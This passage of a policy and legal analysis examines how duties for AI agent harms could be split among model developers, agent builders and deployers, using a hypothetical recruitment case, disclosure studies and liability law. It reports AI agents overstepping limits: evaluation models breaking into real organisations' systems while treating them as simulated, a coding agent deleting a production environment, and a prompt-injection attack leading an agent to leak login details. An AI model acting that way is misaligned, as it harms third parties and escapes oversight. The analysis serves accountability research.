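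A third study comes closer to what a buyer sees. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined a 23-question fact sheet that the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, gives to companies that want to sell them AI. They scored 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people from both sides. Vendors explained fairly well what a product was for. But 21 of the sheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a figure. One vendor answered the performance question with the time its customers saved on writing reports.

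These sheets are voluntary and public, so we cannot tell from them what vendors would disclose in confidence or under a legal duty. We also cannot tell whether the 21 vendors had withheld results, which a duty to disclose could fix, or had never measured anything.

### The company in the middle

Some vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' study wanted to answer but couldn't, because they had built on another company's model and did not know what it was trained on. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) also describes how details of a model's development become harder to find once a third party packages the model into software and sells it. If the staffing firm asked its agent builder about the training data, the builder would probably have to ask the model's developer.

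In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the EU's requirements for high-risk systems into 488 questions that a company would have to ask if it built a recruitment tool on another developer's model. The questions include which features of a candidate the system assumes will predict good work, and what happens to the scores if the developer changes the model. The documents that the developer must give the company leave out the reasons for the developer's main design choices. Punzi and colleagues conclude that the company may be unable to collect the evidence it needs to show that it complies.

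This is a problem for some of the 488 questions, but documents would have done little about harm A, the skewed rejections, because a list of training sources doesn't show how a model will treat a three-year gap in a CV. The builder could find that out by scoring the same applications with and without the gap, and Punzi and colleagues suggest tests of this kind as evidence. For this, the builder needs access to the model, which it has already paid for.

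Information from upstream matters more when the builder has to explain a decision. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a builder that must explain each prediction but cannot probe its suppliers' models as it would its own. The builder has to assemble its explanation from theirs. The result can become less accurate as it passes from company to company, so a rejected applicant may receive an explanation that is fluent but wrong.

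Builders may not ask for safety information. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) catalogued 115 information and documentation problems that developers met when they reused existing models. Of these, 61 were questions about how to use or adapt the model, 26 concerned missing or inaccurate documentation, and 18 were requests for further material, such as the original training settings. People struggling to get a model to run are unlikely to begin by asking about its failures. Some buyers also have little interest in how a product works. A city finance specialist told Kuehnert and colleagues that what mattered was whether the product solved the problem.

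There is some evidence that business customers make companies more transparent. In the transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. But three of the four account for this result, since the fourth, Amazon, scored 39, slightly below the average for all thirteen companies.

### What only the customer knows

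Developers also cannot see everything deployers do. IBM and Writer, the two most open companies in the index, acknowledge that they lack information from deployers about how much customers use their models and for what. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made with HubSpot's Breeze as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which can fully see what the other has contributed.

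A customer could easily report some of this. The agent builder could learn that a new subscriber is a staffing firm by asking one question at sign-up, and the builder's own software can record which tools the firm connects. The builder does not need the applicants' files, and data-protection law might well forbid the firm from sending them. But the sign-up answer soon goes out of date. The firm can connect another tool in a minute or start using the assistant for a new kind of work, and it is unlikely to think of telling the builder each time.

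Mistakes are the most useful thing a deployer can report, because pooled reports can reveal a fault that no single deployer could recognise. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake once in every 1,000 tasks and each deployer gives it ten tasks a day. One deployer will see the mistake about once every hundred days and will probably take it for a fluke. A developer with 1,000 such deployers would hear of about ten cases a day if every case were reported.

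Current arrangements pool little information across companies. As Nugteren explains, the developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. When several companies' products are involved, each company reports what appears in its own logs, and they have no mechanism for combining their findings. The second channel does not cover agents that are not high-risk. Eighteen of the thirty agents in Staufer and colleagues' survey had a programme for reporting security flaws, but a customer would not naturally use one to report that the agent had rejected too many women.

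Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that documented AI incidents are increasing. The increase may come from more failures, more use or more diligent reporting, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many tasks AI systems perform.

Reports would also need careful handling, because even a full log may not reveal the cause of a failure. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues of failed tasks that several AI agents had worked on together. An AI system identified the agent at fault 53.5% of the time and the step that caused the failure only 14.2% of the time. Newer systems would probably do better, but the human experts who labelled the logs needed more than 30 hours and were uncertain about 15 to 30% of the cases. A sensible incident report would describe what happened without assigning fault, which might also make companies less reluctant to file one.

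### What nobody knows before use

If an office assistant offers twenty optional tools, a customer can set it up in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million, before anyone has written an instruction or chosen a task. Most of these combinations presumably work well enough, but no company can test them all, so any test results it discloses will cover only some of them.

Testing the model without its tools avoids this difficulty, but the results may not carry over to the agent. In a simple test, the tester marks the model's answer to a question, but in an agent each output affects what the model reads next, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Tools also bring in text that the tester never saw. Permissions determine whether a bad output has any effect. A model that ranks applicants badly in a test only produces a bad list, but in the staffing firm's assistant the same model sends 340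 letters.

Nugteren gives a measured example of how differently models can behave in combination. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) used two language models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, to write software. Separately, the models produced software with security holes in under 3% of cases. Together they did so in 43%, although neither had violated its own safety specifications. Both models are old, and the study was about people who deliberately combine models to do harm, so the 43% figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary office agent fails. But it does show that a good result for one component doesn't guarantee a good result for the whole system.

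The vending business that Claude ran is a less exact example, but it involved an ordinary commercial task. Gardhouse and colleagues report that in the first trial, Anthropic's employees talked the agent into steep discounts and exploited its prices without it noticing. A test with polite, honest customers would not have revealed these failures.

Staufer and colleagues therefore warn that documents about the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance. They also see an advantage in nearly all the agents depending on three families of models, since evaluators can concentrate on those few. Both points seem right, because a test of the model can reveal a fault that many products share, but not one that a particular builder or customer introduces.

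Somebody has to produce the missing knowledge by testing the agent. Nugteren suggests dividing this work according to what each company can see. Model developers would document what they know about how their models interact with other systems and state plainly what they have not tested. Builders and deployers would test in their own settings. A developer's statement such as "Not tested for recruitment" would take little effort to write and would be more useful to a staffing firm than a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

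One trial may not be enough, because an agent can take a different route each time. If the assistant ranks applicants unasked in three out of ten runs, a single trial has a 70% chance of missing it. Ten independent trials would miss it about 3% of the time. Finding rarer faults takes far more trials, and companies will discover many of them only in real use. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) calls logs and similar records the primary source of information about how a system behaves in practice. Staufer and colleagues found detailed, user-accessible records of the agent's actions for ten of the thirty agents. They could not tell from public sources whether customers could monitor individual runs of many of the business products.

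### Reasons for silence

Companies have several reasons not to share what they know. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that their methods were their advantage over competitors, and that anything they wrote to a government agency might become public under freedom-of-information laws. Contracts with suppliers or customers may forbid disclosure, and details of a safeguard may help someone get around it. Wan and colleagues add that a company that describes its training data may strengthen a copyright claim against itself, and that one that publishes its model's risks may invite lawsuits from customers the model harms.

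These reasons only partly explain why companies withhold information. Eight of the thirteen companies in the transparency index disclosed how they protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google were among them, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. But IBM probably has less to protect than the companies with the most advanced models, because its model is small and anyone can download it.

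Most of the reasons are also objections to publication, but a company can give a fact to the people who need it without publishing it. A model developer could show its test results to agent builders under a confidentiality agreement. An independent tester could run paired applications through the office assistant and report the difference in scores without revealing the builder's instructions. Staufer and colleagues found such third-party testing documented for only three of the thirty agents. An incident report can leave out the customer's name and still include the fact that the assistant made a folder public without asking. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend outside audits and trial projects, and suggest that public buyers share their experiences of a product with one another.

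Trust also helps. A privacy specialist at one city said that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not expect a trap. A small staffing firm that subscribes to an assistant online has no such relationship with the developer, and probably has no one who could interpret a technical answer. A short verdict from an outside tester would help the firm more than the developer's full documentation.

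Fear of liability is harder to deal with. A document shared in confidence may still be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and a company that tested its product and found a fault may be worse off than one that never tested. Controlled access does not change this, and a duty like Colorado's, which covers only known faults, gives companies another reason not to test. The remedy has to be a duty to test, or a liability rule that does not excuse avoidable ignorance.

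### What the companies in the recruitment case needed to know

The table lists the facts that could have prevented the two harms, with the latest time at which each would have been useful.

| Fact | Who needed it, and when | How that company could have learned it |
|---|---|---|
| The model marks down employment gaps (if the fault lay there) | Agent builder, before release | From the model developer's tests, or by scoring paired applications itself |
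| Some customers will use the assistant to fill jobs | Agent builder, before choosing the default settings | By asking trial customers, or simply by thinking about what offices do |
| The assistant can make a folder public without asking | Staffing firm, before connecting its drive | From one sentence in the builder's instructions |
| When told to fill vacancies, the assistant may rank and reject people unasked | Agent builder and staffing firm, before the manager set the task | From repeated trials with invented applications |
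| The scores are lower for women | Staffing firm, before the letters went out | By comparing the scores of men and women |

Disclosure would have been enough to prevent harm B, the public folder. The builder chose the default, so it either knew that the assistant could publish files or could have found out in an afternoon. Telling the firm would have taken the builder almost no effort, and the firm would have needed no expertise to understand the warning.

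For harm A, somebody had to run a test first. If the tendency to mark down gaps came from old files on the firm's own drive, only a trial at the firm would have revealed it. A small firm is unlikely to run ten trials of an office assistant, especially for a task it doesn't know the assistant will take on. The builder could have run them once for all its customers.

The last fact in the table did not exist until the assistant had scored the applications, so no document written in advance could have contained it. It was useful only until the letters went out a little later.

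The builder also needed to hear about both harms the next morning, because its other customers were using the same default settings. If the assistant was not high-risk, the AI Act did not require the staffing firm to tell the builder. The firm faced 340 possible complaints and might prefer to say nothing, in which case the builder would keep selling an assistant that publishes folders without asking.

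## Who can prevent harm while an agent is running

Telling the agent builder about the public folder is useful because the builder can change the default. Knowing about a risk doesn't prevent harm unless someone can act on it, so premise 3, that each party can control its share of the risk, needs a separate test.

### Five points of control

In a post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes four layers that determine how an agent behaves: the model, the harness (the software that runs the agent's loop), the tools and the environment. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the harness as a layer of governance as well as engineering.

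The model developer acts first, through training, which affects every product built on the model. But a model trained to ask before taking drastic steps may fail to do so when it gets an unusual instruction or works on a very long task.

The developer usually has a second opportunity to prevent harm while an agent is running, because most agent builders send text to a model on the developer's computers instead of holding their own copy. The developer can filter that traffic and close an abusive customer's account. Filters work best on requests that look dangerous in themselves. They are less effective on requests such as sharing a folder, which look much the same whether the folder contains lunch menus or passports.

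The limits a builder sets through tools and permissions are firmer because ordinary software enforces them. If the assistant has no tool that can make a folder public, the model can't publish one even if it reasons badly. An agent that operates a whole browser is harder to restrict this way.

The deployer chooses the agent's task, connections and settings, but cannot switch on an option that the developer left out. A person can also approve or refuse an action. The developer decides when the agent must ask for approval, and the deployer decides who answers and how much time that person has.

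| Point of control | Who controls it | Risks it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Model developer | Faults that every product shares, such as a tendency to mark down employment gaps | Faults in the builder's instructions or the customer's files |
| Hosted service | Model developer, if it runs the model itself | Misuse that shows in the text; repeated abuse by one customer | Harm that depends on facts outside the text |
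| Tools, instructions and permissions | Agent builder | Dangerous actions, whatever led the model to request them | Bad judgement in actions the agent needs for its job |
| Connections, settings and task | Deployer | Exposure of particular data; use for unsuitable work | Faults inside the product |
| Human approval | Agent builder and deployer | Single actions that a person can recognise as wrong | Patterns across many actions; mistakes that a hurried reviewer overlooks |

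### Human approval in practice

Legislators rely heavily on the safeguard in the last row of the table, but the evidence for it is discouraging. The software vendor Unless reports Anthropic's figures from a trial of its coding agent, Claude Code, with 1,053 paid testers. The testers approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so that rate is not alarming in itself, but the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had already approved, and testers blocked six that the check would have allowed.

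Anthropic published these figures when it made the automated mode the default, so it had a reason to present them. They also concern computer commands, and a recruiter may be better at spotting an unfair rejection than a programmer is at spotting a bad command. But spending five minutes on each of the 340 rejections would take the recruiter more than 28 hours, which would remove much of the reason for using the assistant.

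A builder can make approval more useful by asking for it less often. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, lets the agent take many routine actions freely and sends only the doubtful ones to an automated reviewer, which blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The agent then gets an explanation and can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. The customer's staff may pay more attention when they see fewer questions, but Cursor largely decides which questions they see.

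Review is easier when there is only one decision and the facts are simple. In August 2026, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager, Luna, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed it and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that somebody first had to remind Luna of a policy Luna had written. A person could check the attendance record in a few minutes. Reading the 340 rejections one at a time, however carefully, would not reveal the bias against women.

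### A new model in an old product

An agent builder may end up selling a different assistant from the one it tested two months earlier, because the model's developer has withdrawn the old version. Sloan (2026), in *Maybe the G in AGI stands for Gemini*, complained about the sudden retirement of Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that he used inside larger programs. In a forum post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro + Antigravity*, another user described being forced to move to its successor on 9 March. The user accepted that the new model performed better in testing, with its hallucination rate down from 88% to 50% on one benchmark, but objected that users could no longer turn off its extended reasoning.

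Google had labelled the old version a preview, so users had some warning that it might not last. Still, the episode shows that a model that is better on average can disrupt a particular product. A more capable model might rank applicants without being asked, where the old one would have waited for instructions. Keeping the old model is not necessarily safer, since the new one may no longer do some of the dangerous things the old one did. The developer decides how much notice to give and how long to keep the old version available, and the builder decides whether to repeat its tests before switching.

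An agent can also change without a new model. Nugteren points out that the EU AI Act treats a substantial modification as a single event, whereas an agent with memory may adapt gradually. If the office assistant keeps notes on which candidates managers prefer, its scoring could drift for months without any single change that would prompt someone to reassess it.

### Models beyond recall

When a developer lets people download a model, it gives up the controls in the second row of the table. It can't filter requests to a copy on someone else's computer, close that person's account or replace the copy with a safer version. If it discovers a serious fault, it can publish a corrected model and a warning, but nobody has to install the new model or read the warning. The developer therefore controls only how it trains the model and whether it publishes it.

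When an honest company runs its own copy of an agent, much of the control the developer loses passes to that company. A staffing firm, for example, can avoid unwanted updates by keeping the same version for years. It can also add whatever filters it likes and deny the agent permission to publish folders. A small firm may lack the skill to do this well. The loss of the developer's filters matters most for deliberate misuse, because a criminal has the skill to replace them but no wish to.

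### Agents that call other companies' agents

Suppose the office assistant asks a background-check company's agent about an applicant, and that agent consults a third company's. Each company can restrict its own agent, but not all three. Nugteren compares this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when one large sell order set off automated trading systems that reacted to one another. They briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off the stock market, although no single system malfunctioned. But trading systems are a special case because they all act on the same prices within fractions of a second.

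Nugteren recommends that agents carry verifiable identifiers and that companies log their interactions, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened after harm occurs. To prevent harm, each company also has to limit what its own agent will do in response to outside messages. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an attack in which someone hid instructions in a web page. An agent read the page for its user, followed the instructions and sent the user's login details to an outside server. Another company's agent could deliver such instructions just as easily.

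The builder has good control over this risk because it decides whether an agent that reads untrusted pages can also access passwords and send data out. Yet Gardhouse and Oueslati note that under the AI Act only model providers must address misuse, while companies that supply agents have general cybersecurity duties. Here the more specific duty falls on the model provider, which has less control over the risk.

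### Actions too fast or final to stop

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to have something like a stop button. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that an agent may act faster than a person can follow, and that stopping it does not always restore a safe state. They report that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment and caused a 13-hour outage. Stopping Kiro after the deletion would not have restored the environment.

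The remedy is to slow or limit the action beforehand. A builder can put deleted files in a recoverable bin, hold outgoing letters as drafts, or cap the number of emails an agent may send without approval. A cap of 20 a night would have held back 320 of the 340 rejection emails until somebody at the staffing firm was back at work. It would have worked even if nobody knew that the emails concerned recruitment. The cap would annoy a customer with a legitimate newsletter to send, but that customer could raise it.

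### The shop trials

The small shop that Claude ran for Anthropic shows how much can depend on the parts around a model. Anthropic supplied the model and the premises. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI agents, built the supporting hardware and software, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices and message customers, who were Anthropic staff.

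The agent lost money in ways that a human shopkeeper would probably have avoided. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but offered them again within days.

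Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent ran on newer models and had better tools, including a stock system that always showed what each item had cost. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. The agent still could not pay for anything without going through a person. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but the trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and instructions all changed and the staff had also grown tired of haggling.

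A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, was of limited help. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic found it had many of the same blind spots. A company that uses one agent to supervise another should probably not treat the supervisor as an independent check.

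Anthropic then let the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions in its newsroom. In the newspaper's account, republished by To Vima, the loss of more than $1,000 built up under the older version, so it is not evidence that the improvements failed outside Anthropic's offices. The newer version refused price cuts for a while, but it failed too when a reporter produced forged board documents suspending the chief executive's authority, and everything became free again.

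The newspaper also had some control. The older version kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it, and the trouble began when the newsroom opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. The journalists were trying to break it, as Anthropic had hoped, so ordinary customers might have done less damage. But a builder could have made both failures much harder by requiring a person to approve any price of zero. Andon Labs has since moved on to the larger shop that Luna manages. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report that this shop was also losing money fast.

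### The tests that reached real companies

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had more serious consequences. Before releasing a model, the company measures how well the model can break into computer systems, partly in mock environments built by outside firms. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In September, it added a fourth incident, from January, and published a fuller assessment.

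An outside firm, Irregular, had built all the environments. They were supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration left an internet connection open, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also left off the filters against hacking that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

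The models then behaved recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems ran it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

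In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September, it had changed its mind and described two faults in the models: biased reasoning about the evidence and a willingness to do harm to finish a task. A separate incident supports the later view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

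Several parties could have prevented or limited the harm:

- Irregular could have checked that its environments were sealed. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.
- Anthropic, as the company running the tests, could have made the same check, set clear limits and watched the runs. It had time to intervene, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.
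- Anthropic, as the model developer, could have trained the models to be more cautious. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.
- The affected organisations could have closed some basic security gaps, such as weak passwords. But they had not agreed to take part, and the two that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion.

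Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that it had no authorisation, but weaker signs hardly affected Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

However, one precaution can depend on another. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The company admits that it had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is isolated, monitor runs as they happen, and state limits as instructions. If somebody leaves a connection open, the instruction "Do not use the internet" still applies, whereas the statement "You have no internet access" becomes false and may encourage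 a model to treat whatever it finds as part of the simulation.

Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in how the incidents looked, although the revised assessment is more critical of Anthropic's models than the first. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Does autonomy abolish the distinction?

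Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the separation between provider and deployer "collapses" when companies assemble agents from parts. They imagine a deployer that downloads a model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. In their view, this changes what the system can do so much that the labels "provider" and "deployer" no longer show who is responsible for its behaviour. They add that the original developer could not have foreseen the agent's steps, because the agent works them out itself.

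The example supports the narrower conclusion that its deployer has done an agent builder's work and should have an agent builder's duties. Osmond and Jego themselves say an agent's autonomy lies in its instructions, permissions, isolation and controlling code, all of which some company chooses. They also say that if an agent reaches personal data it doesn't need, the cause is a developer's failure to restrict access. On their account, autonomy makes an agent's next step harder to predict, but we can still tell who gave it the means to take that step.

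A better reply to the claim of collapse is that control is layered, and lawmakers can assign the duties for each layer to whoever controls it. Both cases support this, because the companies could name specific changes that would have helped, and in the shop some of those changes visibly did. A company could require approval for a price of zero, for example, without predicting that a reporter would forge board minutes.

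The layered view has weaknesses too. Gardhouse and colleagues warn of a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is spread so widely that disclosure between the companies cannot make up for it. If five companies each had a precaution that could have prevented a harm, each can blame the other four. Attaching a separate duty to each precaution makes blame harder to shift, but it adds cost, and some of the precautions will overlap.

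In the recruitment case, the agent builder had the strongest control. It could have held the letters as drafts and required approval for public folders, for every customer at once and without knowing what any of them did. The model developer could only have made harm A, the skewed rejections, less likely, and the staffing firm could have restricted the assistant only if it had thought of the danger. Premise 3 therefore holds for both harms, but the agent builder may have no duties under either Colorado's act or the EU's high-risk rules.

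## Who pays when an agent causes harm

The applicants can try to sue the agent builder under older, more general law even if no AI statute gives it a safety duty. Premise 4 of the case for dividing duties assumes that in such suits, injured people can trace the harm to a party that failed in its duty and can compensate them.

### What a claimant must prove

The most general claim is negligence, or carelessness. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in US law, the claimant must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it. The claimant must also show that the breach caused the harm, that the two are closely enough connected, and that there was a loss. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant, so the claimant must identify a careless human or company.

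A negligence claim against the agent builder over harm B, the public folder, would be fairly strong on carelessness. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions a much-debated definition under which conduct is negligent if the probability of a harm times its size exceeds the benefit of running the risk. Suppose the builder has 5,000 customers, one in 2,000 exposes private files each year, and the average loss is 100,000 euros. The expected loss is then 250,000 euros a year. If the builder could prevent most of it by spending 20,000 euros on a confirmation step, omitting the step is negligent under this definition.

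Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. In the US, a product can be defective because of its manufacture, its design, or inadequate instructions or warnings. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes that manufacturers are generally not responsible for harm from misuse they could not reasonably foresee, or from changes made after the sale. For a design defect, many US courts also ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

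A claimant may also argue that the supplier acted as the customer's agent, in the older legal sense of a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf. The software itself can't be an agent in this sense.

### Suing the supplier of a hiring tool

Derek Mobley sued Workday, but none of the employers, after applying for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

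In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job discrimination case, Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case on that ground. Federal laws against job discrimination define "employer" to include any agent of an employer. A supplier can therefore be liable if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program carries it out.

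The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a supplier knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know about the screening, so they have not discriminated on purpose. Unless the supplier counts as the employers' agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

The court also gave examples of suppliers that would not be agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out every applicant over forty and then emails the rejections, neither the spreadsheet's supplier nor the email program's supplier has a part in the decision.

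The office assistant falls between these examples and Workday's software, because it delivered emails but also chose the 340 people who received them. The court looked at the function the employer had handed over, so the agent builder's silence about recruitment might not protect it, although it would under Colorado's act. The builder would argue that a customer cannot delegate hiring to a company that never offered to do it. The court had no reason to consider that argument, because Workday sells its tools for hiring.

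The 2024 order decided only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would be enough for the case to proceed. It dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of *disparate impact*, where a practice significantly disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent.

In June 2026 the same judge, Rita Lin, allowed a claim that closely resembles harm A, the skewed rejections. The claimants allege that Workday's software treats signs such as employment gaps as a stand-in for disability (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

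More than 15,000 people have joined the age-related part of the case against Workday. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider group claims about race, sex, age and disability. The judge is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

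### Two chatbot cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument, found negligent misrepresentation, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

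The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a company that uses a chatbot to serve customers will struggle to avoid responsibility for what the chatbot tells them. Connecticut has applied a similar principle to hiring. Since October 2026, its law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

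In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the developer of Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the app's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review those rulings and no jury will decide who was at fault.

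The claim against Google matters most for model developers because it suggests that a US court may hold the supplier of an underlying model liable for a defective product that another company sells. But Garcia alleged that Google had been closely involved in building the product, so a developer that only sells access to its model would have a better defence.

### The EU's new product liability rules

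The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, establishes that software is a product and applies strict liability when it is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

Suppose a private clinic uses the office assistant to send patients instructions before surgery. The assistant mixes up two letters, and a patient takes the wrong medicine and needs intensive care. The agent builder never advertised the assistant to clinics, but the directive considers a product's reasonably foreseeable use as well as its presentation, so the builder cannot rely solely on how it marketed the assistant.

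Once the patient has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the builder to disclose relevant evidence, such as the assistant's logs. It must presume that the assistant was defective if any of these is true:

- The builder fails to disclose the evidence.
- The assistant did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

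The court must also presume that a defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect likely existed or that it likely caused her injury. The builder may rebut any of these presumptions.

The second presumption connects compensation to safety duties. If the assistant was a high-risk system and its provider had skipped the required tests, the patient could use that failure as evidence of a defect. She would have fewer mandatory requirements to point to if the assistant was not high-risk.

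The builder owes the patient compensation for her full loss even if the clinic was also careless, and no contract with the clinic can reduce that amount. The builder also remains liable if the defect appeared after the sale but came from software or updates still under the builder's control. The model developer may be liable too, as the maker of a defective component, unless the fault lay in the builder's design. If both are liable, the patient can recover her full loss from either company, a rule called *joint and several liability*.

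The directive is a strong answer to several of the problems with premise 4, but it covers only certain losses. Individuals can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. An office agent is more likely to cause financial loss, a loss of privacy or a missed opportunity than any of these. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

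### Late national laws and a missing directive

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. EU countries have until 9 December to write it into national law, but many will be late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, reported in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

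National laws may also differ where they should not. The Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which might help claimants benefit from a presumption. Lanphear and colleagues doubt whether the directive permits this.

Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. A builder that replaces the model in an agent it has sold for years could therefore change its liability for that agent. In the recruitment case, the builder released the assistant in January 2028, so the new rules apply from the start.

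For other losses, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have given claimants who had to prove fault access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over reviving such rules. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), one of them, Brando Benifei, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal. Until the EU fills them, claimants depend on national fault rules and on special laws such as those on equality and data protection.

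### Harm without provable fault

A claimant may be unable to show that anybody was careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains that a developer's negligence may be hard to prove because an agent can cause harm in ways that are difficult to predict. In harm A, the developer could say that it tested the assistant thoroughly on correspondence, scheduling and paperwork, and that nothing suggested it would start ranking job applicants.

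Strict liability is supposed to solve this problem, but it has limits. US product liability generally does not cover harm from unforeseeable misuse. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Countries may remove this defence in some circumstances, and Finland excludes it altogether. The defence is also narrow. A builder cannot use it if ten trials with invented applications would have revealed that the assistant ranks people without being asked.

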